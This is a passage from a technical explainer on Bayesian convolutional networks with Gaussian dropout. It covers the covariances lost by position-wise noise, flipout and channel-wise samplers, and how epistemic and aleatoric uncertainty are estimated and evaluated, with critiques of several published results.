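Shridhar and colleagues also argue that the Bayesian version reduces overfitting. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary AlexNet without dropout was 83% accurate on the training images and 38% accurate on the validation images. The Bayesian version, with 25 noise samples, was 54% and 37% accurate. The gap was much smaller, but only because the training accuracy fell. Ordinary networks with one and three dropout layers reached validation accuracies of 40% and 38%, so the Bayesian version had no advantage on new images. The published settings also include a separate penalty on large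 weights for the Bayesian networks but none for the ordinary ones, so some of the reduction in overfitting may come from that penalty.

In another experiment, they halved the number of filters in the Bayesian AlexNet to offset its doubled parameters. This raised its accuracy from 73% to 79% on CIFAR-10 and from 36% to 38% on CIFAR-100. Halving the filters in successive layers cuts the number of weights between them to a quarter. Based on the layer sizes they list, the narrower network's convolutional layers have about 1.1 million parameters, including the variances, compared with 2.2 million in the ordinary AlexNet. They did not report results for an ordinary AlexNet of the same reduced width, so the gain may come from the smaller network size.

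## What is lost when every image position gets its own noise?

When one random filter produces a whole feature map, the pre-activations at different positions covary. Position-wise noise is drawn separately for each pre-activation, so it omits these covariances. Because later layers combine many positions, the omission changes the network's output and the objective that training maximises.

### The covariance between two positions

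Let a(p, i) be the input that weight wᵢ multiplies when the filter is at position p. The pre-activation there is

b(p) = Σ a(p, i) wᵢ,

with the same random weights at every p. Its deviation from the mean is Σ a(p, i)(wᵢ − μᵢ). In the product of the deviations at positions p and q, each squared factor (wᵢ − μᵢ)² averages σᵢ². The terms that mix two different weights average zero, because the weights are independent. This leaves

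Cov(b(p), b(q)) = Σ a(p, i) a(q, i) σᵢ².

The formula gives the variance that the second convolution computes when p = q, but giving each position its own noise sets the covariance to zero when p and q differ.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, a filter with weight variances of 0.0625 and 0.0156 covers the pixels 1 and 2 at one position, and 2 and 0 at the next. The covariance is

1 · 2 · 0.0625 + 2 · 0 · 0.0156 = 0.125.

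The variances are 0.125 and 0.25, so the correlation is 0.71.

Pre-activations can be correlated even when their positions don't overlap. Suppose a longer image has the pixels 1, 2, 0, 1, 2. The first and last positions of the filter share no pixels, but both cover the values 1 and 2, so any draw of the filter gives them the same pre-activation and their correlation is 1. Position-wise noise makes the correlation 0, so identical parts of an image get different pre-activations.

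After a ReLU or softplus layer, all inputs are zero or positive, so all the covariances are too. Negative covariances require negative inputs, which are common in the first layer because many training pipelines centre the pixel values on zero. A patch and its photographic negative would then have a correlation of −1.

### Averages, maxima and differences

Many networks average each feature map before the final classification, and noise that is independent at each position mostly cancels in that average. Suppose a 1 × 1 filter has a single weight with mean θ = 1 and α = 0.25, so its standard deviation is 0.5, and the input is 1 at all 64 positions. With a shared filter, every pre-activation equals the drawn weight, so their average also has a standard deviation of 0.5. With position-wise noise, the standard deviation of the average is 0.5/√64 = 0.0625, which is too small by a factor of eight.

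Suppose the network's decision depends on whether this average exceeds 0.5. With the shared filter, the average falls below 0.5 in 16% of draws. With position-wise noise, the threshold is eight standard deviations from the mean, so the decision would practically never change. Applying a ReLU before averaging makes little difference. The standard deviation is then 0.49 with the shared filter and 0.061 with position-wise noise.

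The error grows with the number of positions a feature covers. If the input is 1 at k positions and 0 at the others, position-wise noise understates the standard deviation of the average by a factor of √k. There is no error for a feature at a single position, but the factor is 4 for a texture that fills a quarter of the map and 8 for one that fills all 64 positions.

Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, also changes the mean. In the same example, the output of a 2 × 2 window has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 when the positions share a filter. With position-wise noise, the output is the largest of four independent draws, which has a mean of about 1.51 and a standard deviation of 0.35. The network can learn to allow for the higher mean, but only if it gets the same kind of noise at test time.

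Position-wise noise can also overstate uncertainty. A later edge-detecting filter subtracts one position from its neighbour. In a uniform region, the difference is 0 for every draw of a shared filter, because both positions change together. With position-wise noise, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.71, so the noise creates edges that are not in the image. The variance of a deep network's output could therefore be too large or too small, although averaging over whole maps, which usually comes near the end, tends to make it too small.

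### A separate filter at every position

Position-wise noise is exact for a layer in which every position draws its own filter independently from the same q. This is a locally connected layer, which has separate weights at each position, except that all positions have the same μ and σ. Each pre-activation has the same mean and variance as in the convolutional layer, but the covariances between positions are zero because no two positions share a random weight.

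*Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) applies binary dropout to every element of a convolutional layer's output before pooling. This amounts to giving each filter a separate random variable at each image patch, with the same mean at every patch. The noise can therefore remove a filter at one patch and keep it at the next, which is impossible under a posterior over a single shared filter.

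The objective for position-wise noise is therefore not the ELBO of the shared-filter network, because its expected log-likelihood belongs to the network with separate filters. It isn't the ELBO of that other network either, which would need a KL term for every position's filter. (For fixed α and a log-uniform prior, the KL terms are constant, so their number does not affect training.)

Suppose a small regression in which the network's output is the average over the 64 positions in the earlier example, and the targets have mean 1 and noise variance 1. Noise penalises large weights, so with α fixed at 0.25 and a log-uniform prior, the best mean weight for a shared filter is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. Position-wise noise makes that penalty 64 times weaker, which raises the best mean to 1/(1 + 0.25/64) = 0.996, and more data would not remove the difference.

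If the weight has a N(0, 1) prior and its posterior variance is learned from 640 training examples, the exact answer is 1/641, about 0.0016. Training with a shared filter gives this value. Training with position-wise noise gives 1/11, about 0.091, because the objective barely penalises noise that averages out across positions. The maximum of that objective is about 2.0 above log p(D), so it is not a true lower bound on log p(D).

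Learning the variance partly makes up for the missing covariances. Spread over 64 positions, a weight variance of 0.091 gives a predictive variance of 0.0014, close to the exact 0.0016. But this compensation works only for images like those in the training set. If the input is 1 at one position and 0 elsewhere, the predictive variance is 58 times too high. The same error occurs on the original images if one trains with position-wise noise and then draws whole filters at test time. Plain Gaussian dropout cannot compensate this way because its α is fixed.

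### The case for separate filters

Walker, Khajehnejad and Razi (2025) deliberately drew separate filters in *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks*. A unit in their binary networks outputs 1 if its pre-activation exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Units in their spiking networks also have an internal state that carries over between time steps. The derivative of a step from 0 to 1 is zero almost everywhere, so it is useless for gradient descent. Gaussian noise on the weights solves this problem by making each unit's probability of outputting 1 change smoothly with μ and σ.

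With a shared filter, the probability that a single unit outputs 1 is still easy to compute, but the units in a feature map depend on each other. In the example with 64 positions and a threshold of 0, each unit has a 97.7% chance of outputting 1. The chance that all 64 output 1 is also 97.7% with a shared filter, but only 23% with separate filters. Walker and colleagues argue that this dependence makes the noise distribution complex to work with in their gradient estimator, and that independent draws make it straightforward. They redraw the weights at every time step for the same reason.

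Their experiments show that networks can learn with this kind of noise, but don't compare it with a shared filter. On CIFAR-10, the full Bayesian version of a binary network was 88.0% accurate with sampled noise and 88.3% accurate with mean weights. A conventional version with batch normalisation, a standard way of rescaling pre-activations, was 91.1% accurate. The spiking version was 93.5% accurate at recognising gestures and 85.1% at recognising spoken digits, compared with 94% and 84.3% for its conventional counterpart. Both of these differences were within the variation between runs.

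Sampling a separate filter at each image position is reasonable when the noise is meant to provide usable gradients and limit overfitting. Wen and colleagues note that variational dropout performs well in architectures where local reparameterisation is not exact. Neither point is evidence that the spread of the predictions represents uncertainty about one shared filter. Walker and colleagues also tuned the weight of the KL term, which they acknowledge weakens the probabilistic interpretation of their model.

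### Evidence on the size of the effect

Direct measurements of the omitted covariances in trained convolutional networks are hard to find. One could make them by taking a fitted q, sampling whole filters in one set of runs and independent noise at each position in another, and comparing the variances of the pooled features and the final outputs.

The closest evidence concerns untrained networks. In *Why bigger is not always better*, Aitchison (2020) compared linear convolutional networks with linear locally connected ones by drawing 10,000 sets of weights from the prior. He measured how much each network's internal representation, summarised by inner products of its activations, varied between draws. The inputs were either white noise or uniform across the image. The type of input made no difference for locally connected networks, but convolutional networks varied more than locally connected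 ones when the input was uniform. Similarly, the error in the pooling example is largest when every position has the same input.

*Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) cites a 2019 finding that the effect of weight sharing disappears in networks with infinitely many filters and isotropic priors, under which weights are independent and have equal variance. Covariances might drop out if the next layer forms the sum Σ v(p)b(p), where the weights v(p) are independent with mean zero. The covariance between positions p and q is then multiplied by v(p)v(q) in the variance of the sum, and this product averages to zero over many units. Average pooling gives every position the same positive weight, so it doesn't remove the covariances in this way. The argument also doesn't cover trained networks, which have finitely many filters and weights that are no longer independent draws with mean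 zero.

Some methods that compute variances without sampling also drop these covariances. *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation* (2019) assumes that the covariance matrix is diagonal in networks that alternate convolutions and ReLUs. A layer with 64 feature maps of 32 × 32 has 65,536 values, so its full covariance matrix would have about 4.3 billion entries. The paper argues that independent dropout noise on a layer's inputs produces covariances only between nearby outputs. This holds for input noise, but noise on a filter can correlate outputs at opposite corners of an image.

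Li, Klasson and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning*, also drop correlations between pre-activations to speed up computation. They do this after fitting the posterior, so unlike position-wise noise during training, the approximation doesn't change what the network learns.

### Why it is easier to draw the filter

One could try to repair position-wise noise by computing the full covariance matrix of a feature map and sampling from it. Gal and Ghahramani write a convolution as a matrix product, with one row of inputs for each image patch. Let A be this matrix. For one output channel, the pre-activations are

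b = Aμ + A diag(σ)ε,

where diag(σ) is a diagonal matrix of the weights' standard deviations and ε contains one draw from N(0, 1) for each weight. The covariance matrix is A diag(σ²)Aᵀ. Its rank, the number of independent directions in which the feature map can vary, is at most the number of weights that feed the output channel.

In a layer with 3 × 3 filters and 64 input channels, that number is 3 · 3 · 64 = 576. A 32 × 32 feature map has 1,024 positions, so at least 448 directions have no variance. Position-wise noise adds variance in those directions too, so it produces feature maps that no filter could. In the pooling example, the rank is 1, so noise in the shared filter can only brighten or darken the whole map, while position-wise noise makes it speckled.

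We can sample b exactly from its formula by drawing the filter and convolving it with the input. For one output channel and one image, this takes 576 random numbers and about 590,000 multiplications. Computing the distinct entries of the covariance matrix would take about 500 times as many multiplications, even before any sampling.

Sampling pre-activations with the correct covariances is more practical in layers with very small feature maps. The last layers of the VGG network that Shridhar and colleagues used have 4,608 weights per output channel but only 2 × 2 positions, so the covariance matrix of a channel's pre-activations is 4 × 4, with ten distinct entries. Computing all ten takes 2.5 times as much work as computing the four variances alone. Sampling the four pre-activations jointly from this matrix would be an exact form of local reparameterisation for a convolutional layer. If a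 feature map has only one position, the ordinary version is already exact.

Drawing one filter for the whole minibatch brings back the covariance between images, and drawing one for each image requires grouped convolutions. A compromise is to split the minibatch into parts that each use a different filter. Using four filters cuts the covariance term to about a quarter. This happens automatically when four processors share a batch and each draws its own noise. Wen and colleagues found that this reduced the variance, but less than flipout did.

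### How flipout works

Flipout draws one random perturbation Δ of the mean weights for the whole minibatch, then changes its signs at random for each image. The perturbations of different weights must be independent and symmetric around zero, as they are in Gaussian dropout with independent weight noise. Reversing the sign of a symmetric perturbation doesn't change its distribution, so every image gets weights from the correct q, and the gradient is right on average.

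Choosing a separate sign for every weight would be as much work as drawing separate weights. Flipout instead draws a list s with one sign per input channel and a list r with one sign per output channel. The perturbation of a weight from input i to output j becomes rⱼsᵢ times its original value. One can apply these signs to the data instead of the weights:

b = A * μ + r ⊙ ((s ⊙ A) * Δ).

Here A is again the layer's input and * is convolution. Both convolutions use the same filters for all images, so they run as ordinary batched operations.

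For example, suppose a unit has two input channels with values 1 and 2, a mean pre-activation of 0, and perturbations of 0.3 and 0.1. An image with s = (+1, +1) and r = +1 has a pre-activation of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. If s = (+1, −1) instead, the result is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Setting r = −1 reverses the sign of either result.

In a convolutional layer, the signs must be the same at all positions within an image. Each image then has one valid set of filters, and all the covariances between its positions are correct. Drawing new signs at every pixel would make the positions uncorrelated, which is the same error that position-wise noise causes.

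The images in a minibatch are not fully independent, because they all use perturbations of the same size. Wen and colleagues' variance theorem separates this effect from the effect of the signs. Let V be the gradient variance for a single example, and M the batch size. Let C₁ be the covariance between examples that comes from using the same random signs, and C₂ the covariance that remains because they use the same Δ. The gradient variances are:

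- separate filters for each image: V/M
- one filter set for the minibatch: V/M + ((M−1)/M) · (C₁ + C₂)
- flipout: V/M + ((M−1)/M) · C₂

Since C₁ cannot be negative, flipout never has higher variance than a single shared draw. In every network Wen and colleagues tested, V was much larger than C₁, and C₁ was much larger than C₂. Flipout's variance kept falling in proportion to 1/M up to batches of about 8,000, including in a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

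A simple case shows why C₂ is small. Suppose all images are the same, the mean prediction is correct, and the loss is the squared error of one pre-activation. This pre-activation has 576 equally important weights, nine in each of 64 channels. The gradient for the spread of one weight contains the product of that weight's noise and the noise on each of the 576 weights. On average, the random signs cancel the products between different channels and leave those within the same channel. C₂ is then 10/577, or 1.7%, of the total covariance.

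Flipout varies the filters less within a minibatch when the first layer has only one input channel, as in a network for grey-scale digits, because each filter then has just two versions, μ + Δ and μ − Δ.

### What flipout gains in practice

Wen and colleagues trained a Bayesian network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on MNIST, in batches of 8,192. As in their fully connected network, flipout needed about a third as many iterations as a single shared draw. Each iteration took about twice as much computation because flipout adds a second convolution, so training was about 1.5 times faster. The test error showed no loss of generalisation. They left out local reparameterisation because it does not give an unbiased gradient in a convolutional network.

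Flipout probably helps less at ordinary batch sizes. Until the batch is large enough for the variance of a shared draw to level off, most of the variance comes from the V/M term, which flipout does not reduce. Flipout would then double the computation and improve the gradient very little.

Several recent studies have used flipout anyway. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Convective Initiation Nowcasting Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) chose it over a shared weight draw for a Bayesian ResNet that predicts where storms will form, because flipout has lower variance. *C-LoRA* (2025) uses it to speed up sampling in low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust a language model.

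Flipout can also produce many predictions for one input at once. *Providing Machine Learning Potentials with High Quality Uncertainty Estimates* (2025) points out that copies of the same input in a batch give identical outputs if they all use one weight draw. With flipout, the outputs differ, but the copies still share the same Δ, so adding copies cannot fully replace drawing new values of Δ. For one pre-activation with 64 equally important input channels, the variance across copies has a typical error of about 18%, however many copies are used.

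Redrawing flipout's signs is a problem when two passes through a network must use the same weights. Farris, Artrith and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification*, modelled the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them, which are derivatives of the energy. Their software reused the weight draw for both calculations but generated new signs each time, so the energies and forces came from different effective weights. They excluded flipout from the models trained on forces. Storing the signs with the weights should avoid the problem. Farris and colleagues also describe local reparameterisation as particularly effective for convolutional layers, but they don't mention that it ignores the covariances between positions.

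### Noise on whole channels

Correlated weight noise has an exact sampler that needs only one convolution. For each image, the sampler draws a new number ξ from N(1, α) for each input channel and multiplies the whole channel by it. Because convolution is linear, this is the same as multiplying all the filter weights for that channel by ξ. Every position in an image therefore uses the same random filter, so the covariances between positions are correct. The method extends to convolutions what Kingma and colleagues did for fully connected layers.

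As in fully connected layers, this q is much more restricted. The layer with 64 input channels uses only 64 random numbers per image. The sampler can't replace the others when every weight needs independent noise.

Ordinary Gaussian dropout on a feature map draws a separate number for each pixel instead of each channel, which does not correspond to noise on a shared filter. In the one-dimensional example, the pixel with value 2 meets the weight −0.25 at the first position and the weight 0.5 at the second. Its noise gives the two pre-activations a covariance of

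0.25 · (2 · (−0.25)) · (2 · 0.5) = −0.125.

A shared random filter gives +0.125, and position-wise noise gives 0. The variances of the two pre-activations are the same in all three cases, so the difference can't be detected from the variances alone.

### Comparing the samplers

The table compares the methods for the layer with 3 × 3 filters, 64 input and 64 output channels, and 32 × 32 feature maps, with a minibatch of 128 images.

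| Method | Covariances between positions | Gradient variance in large batches | Random numbers | Multiplications in convolutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter set per minibatch | Correct | Levels off | 36,864 | 4.8 billion |
| Separate filter set per image | Correct | Falls as 1/M | 4.7 million | 4.8 billion, in grouped convolutions |
| Flipout | Correct | Falls almost as 1/M | 36,864 and 16,384 signs | 9.7 billion |
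| Noise on whole channels | Correct for correlated weight noise | Falls as 1/M | 8,192 | 4.8 billion |
| Position-wise noise | Set to zero | Falls as 1/M | 8.4 million | 9.7 billion |

Flipout and position-wise noise take the same number of multiplications, but flipout needs far fewer random numbers and keeps the covariances. Position-wise noise still has the advantage of a single noise variable per pre-activation, which made gradients less noisy in fully connected layers, but in a convolutional layer it also biases the gradient. Larger batches reduce gradient noise but not bias, so flipout is the better use of a second convolution when approximating the posterior over a shared filter. With small batches, sampling one set of filters per minibatch is usually enough.

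## How are uncertainty estimates computed from the noisy network?

After training, a network with Gaussian dropout has a mean θ and a noise variance α for each weight. Standard dropout then switches the noise off and runs the network once with the mean weights. This gives a single set of class probabilities with no spread, so estimating epistemic uncertainty requires leaving the noise on and running the network several times.

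### Averaging the passes

The procedure for one image is short:

1. Run the image through the network T times, with new noise each time. Let pₜ be the probability that pass t gives to a particular class.
2. Average the T values to get the predicted probability p̄.
3. Average pₜ(1 − pₜ) to get the aleatoric variance.
4. Average (pₜ − p̄)² to get the epistemic variance.

The two variances always add up to p̄(1 − p̄):

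p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/T) Σ pₜ(1 − pₜ) + (1/T) Σ (pₜ − p̄)².

The left side is the variance of a label that equals 1 with probability p̄ and 0 otherwise. On the right, the aleatoric term measures the randomness within each pass, and the epistemic term measures how much the predictions vary between passes. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) derives this split from the law of total variance.

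Suppose a class gets a probability of 0.9 in one pass and 0.5 in another. The mean is 0.7. The aleatoric variance is (0.9 · 0.1 + 0.5 · 0.5)/2 = (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17, and the epistemic variance is (0.2² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.04. The total is 0.21, which equals 0.7 · 0.3. Two passes that both gave 0.7 would have the same total, but all of it would be aleatoric. The total therefore depends only on the mean prediction, while the split depends on how much the passes disagree.

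With several classes, one can sum their variances. Shridhar and colleagues use a matrix version of the formula, with these variances on the diagonal and the covariances between classes elsewhere.

A more common split uses entropy, as *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) notes. The total is the entropy of the averaged prediction, the aleatoric part is the average entropy of the single passes, and the epistemic part is the difference. If the example has only two classes, these are 0.61, 0.51 and 0.10 in natural logarithms, so the epistemic share is 17%, compared with 19% for the variances. One measure can change when the other doesn't. If both passes gave probabilities 0.2 lower, at 0.7 and 0.3, the epistemic variance would stay at 0.04, but the entropy version would fall from 0.10 to 0.08.

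For regression, each pass outputs a mean and a variance. The average of the variances is the aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means is the epistemic uncertainty. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) uses this method for optical pulse measurements, but notes that the two estimates tend to be significantly correlated. Some correlation is natural because noisy examples are often rare in the training data. In classification, the two are also correlated because the formula makes both small whenever p̄ is close to 0 or 1.

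Dividing by T, the number of passes, makes the epistemic variance estimate too low on average when T is small. The estimate averages half of the true variance with two passes and 90% of it with ten. Dividing by T − 1 instead removes this bias but leaves a random error. If the probabilities are roughly Gaussian across passes, the typical error is √(2/(T − 1)) times the true variance, or 47% of it with 10 passes, 29% with 25 and 14% with 100.

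### One filter per pass or noise at every position

Shridhar and colleagues write the prediction as an average over T draws of the weights, but their convolutional layers draw noise for every pre-activation instead. In a fully connected layer, this makes no difference to the prediction for one image. In a convolutional layer, separate noise at each position generally produces feature maps that no single filter could produce, so the forward pass doesn't evaluate any single network from the weight posterior. A pass does evaluate a single network if it draws one set of filters and uses it at every position.

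Position-wise noise also loses its main advantage at test time, because prediction needs no gradients. If the filters are sampled instead, each layer needs one convolution rather than two. All test images can share the same sampled filters in each pass, because each image's uncertainty estimate depends only on how its own predictions vary between passes.

Changing the sampler after training can cause a different problem. In the earlier regression with 64 positions, training with position-wise noise gave a weight variance far too large for drawing whole filters. The sound choice is to use shared filters in both training and prediction, for example by training with flipout.

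Such a mismatch is easy to create by accident. According to ecosyste.ms' *PyTorch-BayesianCNN* (2018), a catalogue entry for the code of Shridhar and colleagues, the software has one layer type that samples weights and another that samples pre-activations. Users choose between them in a configuration file, so a published uncertainty estimate is hard to interpret unless readers know which layer type was used in training and at test time.

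### Pixel maps and regions

Some networks classify every pixel, for example to outline a tumour in a scan. Repeated passes give a map of the uncertainty at each pixel. Suppose the last layer has a single weight with mean 1 and α = 0.25, its input is 1 at all 100 pixels of a region, and the network labels a pixel as tumour if its pre-activation exceeds 0.5. Each pixel gets that label in 84% of passes with either sampler, so both samplers give the same uncertainty map.

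With one filter per pass, all 100 pixels change together, so the tumour's estimated area is 100 pixels in 84% of passes and 0 in the rest, with a standard deviation of 37 pixels. With position-wise noise, the area is about 84 pixels in every pass, with a standard deviation of only 3.7. A doctor who saw the second estimate would think the area was known precisely, even though the network's predictions leave it uncertain whether there is a tumour at all.

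The correct way to estimate the area's uncertainty is to compute the area in each pass with a shared filter and then take the spread of those areas. The same applies to any average over a region. The pixel map isn't enough to recover this uncertainty. Adding up the 100 pixel variances and taking the square root also gives 3.7, because this assumes that the pixels are independent.

The pixel maps agree in this example only because the noise is in the last layer. If earlier layers are also noisy, each output pixel combines several noisy positions, and position-wise noise can make even a single pixel's variance too low or too high.

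### The 2018 uncertainty values

Shridhar and colleagues also changed how the network turns its final scores into probabilities. The standard function, softmax, exponentiates each score and divides by the sum over classes. They replaced the exponential with softplus, partly so that the whole network used one type of nonlinear function. After normalisation, softplus often gives small probabilities that are further from zero than softmax's, although they argued that softplus gets close to zero more easily. With scores of 5 and −4, softmax gives the second class a probability of 0.0001, and softplus normalisation gives it 0.004.

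The table shows their uncertainty values, averaged over classes and training epochs.

| Network and dataset | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, MNIST | 0.00110 | 0.0004 | 99% |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 0.00110 | 0.0019 | 99% |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.00110 | 0.0026 | 98% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.00099 | 0.0013 | 85% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.00099 | 0.0002 | 73% |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 0.00099 | 0.0404 | 69% |

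They conclude that epistemic uncertainty falls as accuracy rises. This holds for VGG and LeNet-5, but not for AlexNet. Its epistemic value on CIFAR-10, where it misclassifies 27% of images, is the lowest in the table, and its value on MNIST, where it misclassifies 1%, is almost ten times higher. Even where the pattern holds within a dataset, network size could also explain it. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes how epistemic uncertainty can shrink as a model's capacity grows, even when the training data remain just as limited.

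The estimated aleatoric uncertainty is the same for all three networks on each dataset. Shridhar and colleagues take this as a sign that the measure reflects only the data. However, the estimate is higher for MNIST than for CIFAR-10, although MNIST's digits are much easier to classify.

They then tested the measure by adding Gaussian noise to an MNIST image at four levels, with standard deviations from 0 to 0.3. The aleatoric value from VGG stayed constant to six decimal places, although a useful measure should rise as an image becomes harder to read. Even if this noise was too weak to matter, randomness in the forward passes would normally change the later decimals.

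Their explanation is that all the images in a batch had the same noise level, and that normalising within the batch makes the measure capture differences between those images rather than between batches. This doesn't match their formula, which normalises over the classes of a single image. If the software did normalise over a batch, its outputs were not class probabilities, and the variance split does not apply to them.

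If the outputs were class probabilities, these values would imply extreme overconfidence. The total variance summed over classes is 1 − Σp̄², which is at least 1 minus the largest p̄. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the total variance is about 0.0012 per class, or 0.012 summed over the ten classes. Its average confidence would therefore be at least 98.8%, compared with a validation accuracy of 73%.

For LeNet-5 with softmax, the guide by Shridhar and colleagues gives aleatoric values of 0.0096 on MNIST and 0.1920 on CIFAR-10, which differ from those in the table. The CIFAR-10 value is twenty times the MNIST value, and it is expected to be higher. The epistemic values, 0.0026 and 0.0404, are identical to those in the table, but changing the output function changes every pₜ and so would be unlikely to leave both the same to four decimal places. The CIFAR-10 aleatoric value also can't be an average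 over ten classes, because such an average is at most 0.09.

These numbers are therefore weak evidence that the measure works. Because they are averages over whole datasets, they also can't show whether the network was more uncertain about the images it got wrong. A more informative test would be to compare uncertainty on MNIST with uncertainty on notMNIST, a set of letters, and the software includes a script for this.

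### Passing means and variances through the network

Repeated passes take time, which matters for a system that must respond immediately. Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues avoid them with Calibrated Variance Propagation, which computes a mean and a variance for every activation in one pass (*Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, 2026). This pass takes about two to three times as long as an ordinary one.

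For a weighted sum of inputs, suppose each input has mean m and variance v, and its weight has mean μ and variance σ². The output mean is Σ μm, and the output variance is

Σ [(σ² + μ²)v + σ²m²].

When the inputs are fixed, v = 0 and this becomes the variance used in local reparameterisation. The additional term carries forward the uncertainty from earlier layers. The same rule applies to a convolution.

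A ReLU needs a different rule. If its input is Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s, the output has

mean h = mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s) and variance s²Φ(m/s) + h(m − h),

where φ is the density of the standard Gaussian and Φ the probability below a given value. In the earlier example, the pre-activation had mean 0 and variance 0.125, so the ReLU output has mean 0.14 and variance 0.043. If the next weight has mean 0.5 and α = 0.25, its output has mean 0.07 and variance 0.015.

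Li and colleagues used a simpler rule that treats each nonlinear function as a straight line around the mean. For the ReLU in the example, this gives a mean of 0. Their hidden layers therefore have the same means as a network without noise, and only the variances reflect uncertainty about the weights.

Modern networks also contain normalisation layers, which subtract the average of a group of activations and divide by their standard deviation. When the activations are random, so is the divisor. Wieczorek and colleagues replace the squared divisor with its expected value. For a group of D activations, this is the variance of their means plus (1 − 1/D) times their average variance. Two activations with means of 1 and −1 and variances of 0.5 give 1 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 1.25. Ignoring the noise would give 1, so the layer would divide by too small a number.

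The method draws several sets of final scores from the propagated Gaussian, applies softmax to each set and averages the resulting probabilities. This adds very little time because it repeats only the last step. One could also use the sampled probabilities in the variance formula to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

The method drops all correlations between activations, including those between image positions, and treats the weights of each layer as independent of its inputs. It also treats a layer's input x and its output as independent when a shortcut adds them. If the layer copied x, the sum would be 2x, which has four times the variance of x, but the method would give only twice the variance. Wieczorek and colleagues estimate that storing full covariances in a transformer would take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much memory as an ordinary pass.

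To correct for these errors, they multiply the variances after certain layers by factors fitted on held-out data. One factor per layer cannot fully account for the missing correlations, because the correction needed after average pooling depends on how many positions a feature covers.

Wieczorek and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and on five transformers. The table gives the ResNet-50 results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Its last column gives the share of images the network can classify, starting with its most confident predictions, while keeping the error rate among them below 0.5%. Temperature scaling divides the network's final scores by one number fitted on held-out data.

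| Method | Relative time | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error | Answered at 0.5% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean weights | 1.0 | 77.2% | 0.89 | 3.5 points | 7.1% |
| Mean weights with temperature scaling | 1.0 | 77.2% | 0.88 | 1.3 points | 10.2% |
| Four sampled passes | 4.0 | 76.9% | 0.89 | 1.6 points | 10.3% |
| Method of Li and colleagues | 2.6 | 77.2% | 0.88 | 1.4 points | 10.1% |
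| Calibrated Variance Propagation | 2.9 | 77.5% | 0.86 | 1.4 points | 10.8% |

The gains for the convolutional network are small. Temperature scaling has a slightly lower calibration error with no extra computation, and the difference in the last column is about as large as its margin of error. Accuracy with sampling was also still rising, from 76.4% with two passes to 76.9% with four. The method helped some transformers more. When judging whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of photographs, it answered 14.6% of cases at 0.5% error, compared with 8.5% for mean weights and 14.0% for four sampled passes.

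Removing all the fitted factors raised the average calibration error over the six benchmarks from 2.2 to 4.1 points and lowered the share answered at 0.5% error from 19.1% to 17.2%.

All these networks had a mean-field Gaussian posterior from IVON, an optimiser that learns a variance for each weight. The propagation rules need only the mean and variance of each weight, so they would also apply to Gaussian dropout with σ² = αθ², but the results don't show how well they would work there.

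### Using one noisy network to explore

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns which actions to take from the rewards they bring. It has to explore, because the best strategy it has found so far may only be a local optimum. With Thompson sampling, the agent explores by drawing a single model of the environment from the posterior, rather than averaging over many, and acting as if that model were true. Where the rewards are still uncertain given the data, different draws lead the agent to try different actions.

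*EVaDE* (Aravindan, Mittal and Lee, 2025) applies this idea to Atari games using Gaussian dropout. It builds on SimPLe, which trains a network to predict the next game frame and reward, then trains an agent mostly inside this simulation. *EVaDE* adds three kinds of noisy convolutional layer to the part of the network that predicts rewards. Each trainable weight in these layers is θ(1 + σε), so α = σ², and training adjusts both θ and σ.

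- The interaction layer is an ordinary convolution with noisy weights. It changes the predicted reward for objects being close together, such as a ball touching a brick.
- The weighting layer multiplies each channel by one noisy number, making the events that channel detects more or less important.
- The translation layer mixes each pixel with its neighbours in the same row and column of its channel, which slightly shifts the objects.

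In each of 30 rounds, the agent collects 3,200 steps in the real game and the network trains on all the data so far. The algorithm then draws one set of noisy weights and keeps it while the agent trains in the simulation. Redrawing the noise at each step would leave the agent no consistent alternative to pursue. The algorithm draws whole filters, so an event gets the same altered reward anywhere on the screen. With position-wise noise, the reward for hitting a brick would depend on the brick's location.

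Aravindan and colleagues tested this on 26 games with about 100,000 real steps each and averaged the results over five training runs. They scaled the scores so that random play gets 0 and a human gets 1. The noisy version had a mean score of 0.682, compared with 0.525 for SimPLe on the same schedule, and a median of 0.267, compared with 0.151. It did better in 23 of the 26 games, and a paired test across games gave a one-sided p-value of 0.003.

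On a random subset of 12 games, SimPLe scored 0.52. Adding only the interaction layers raised this to 0.56, only the weighting layers to 0.65, and only the translation layers to 0.69. Adding all three raised it to 0.77. The translation layers add just 4,000 parameters to a reward model of about 10 million, so a larger network is unlikely to explain their gain. But the experiments did not test the same layers without noise, which would have separated the effect of random exploration from that of the new layer designs.

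Aravindan and colleagues point out that the noise can help even if it approximates the posterior poorly, as long as it gets the agent out of local optima. Later data can then correct any false rewards the agent pursued. The game scores therefore show that Gaussian dropout on shared filters can produce useful variety, but they don't show whether the amount of variety matches how much the agent doesn't know.

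## How reliable are the uncertainty estimates?

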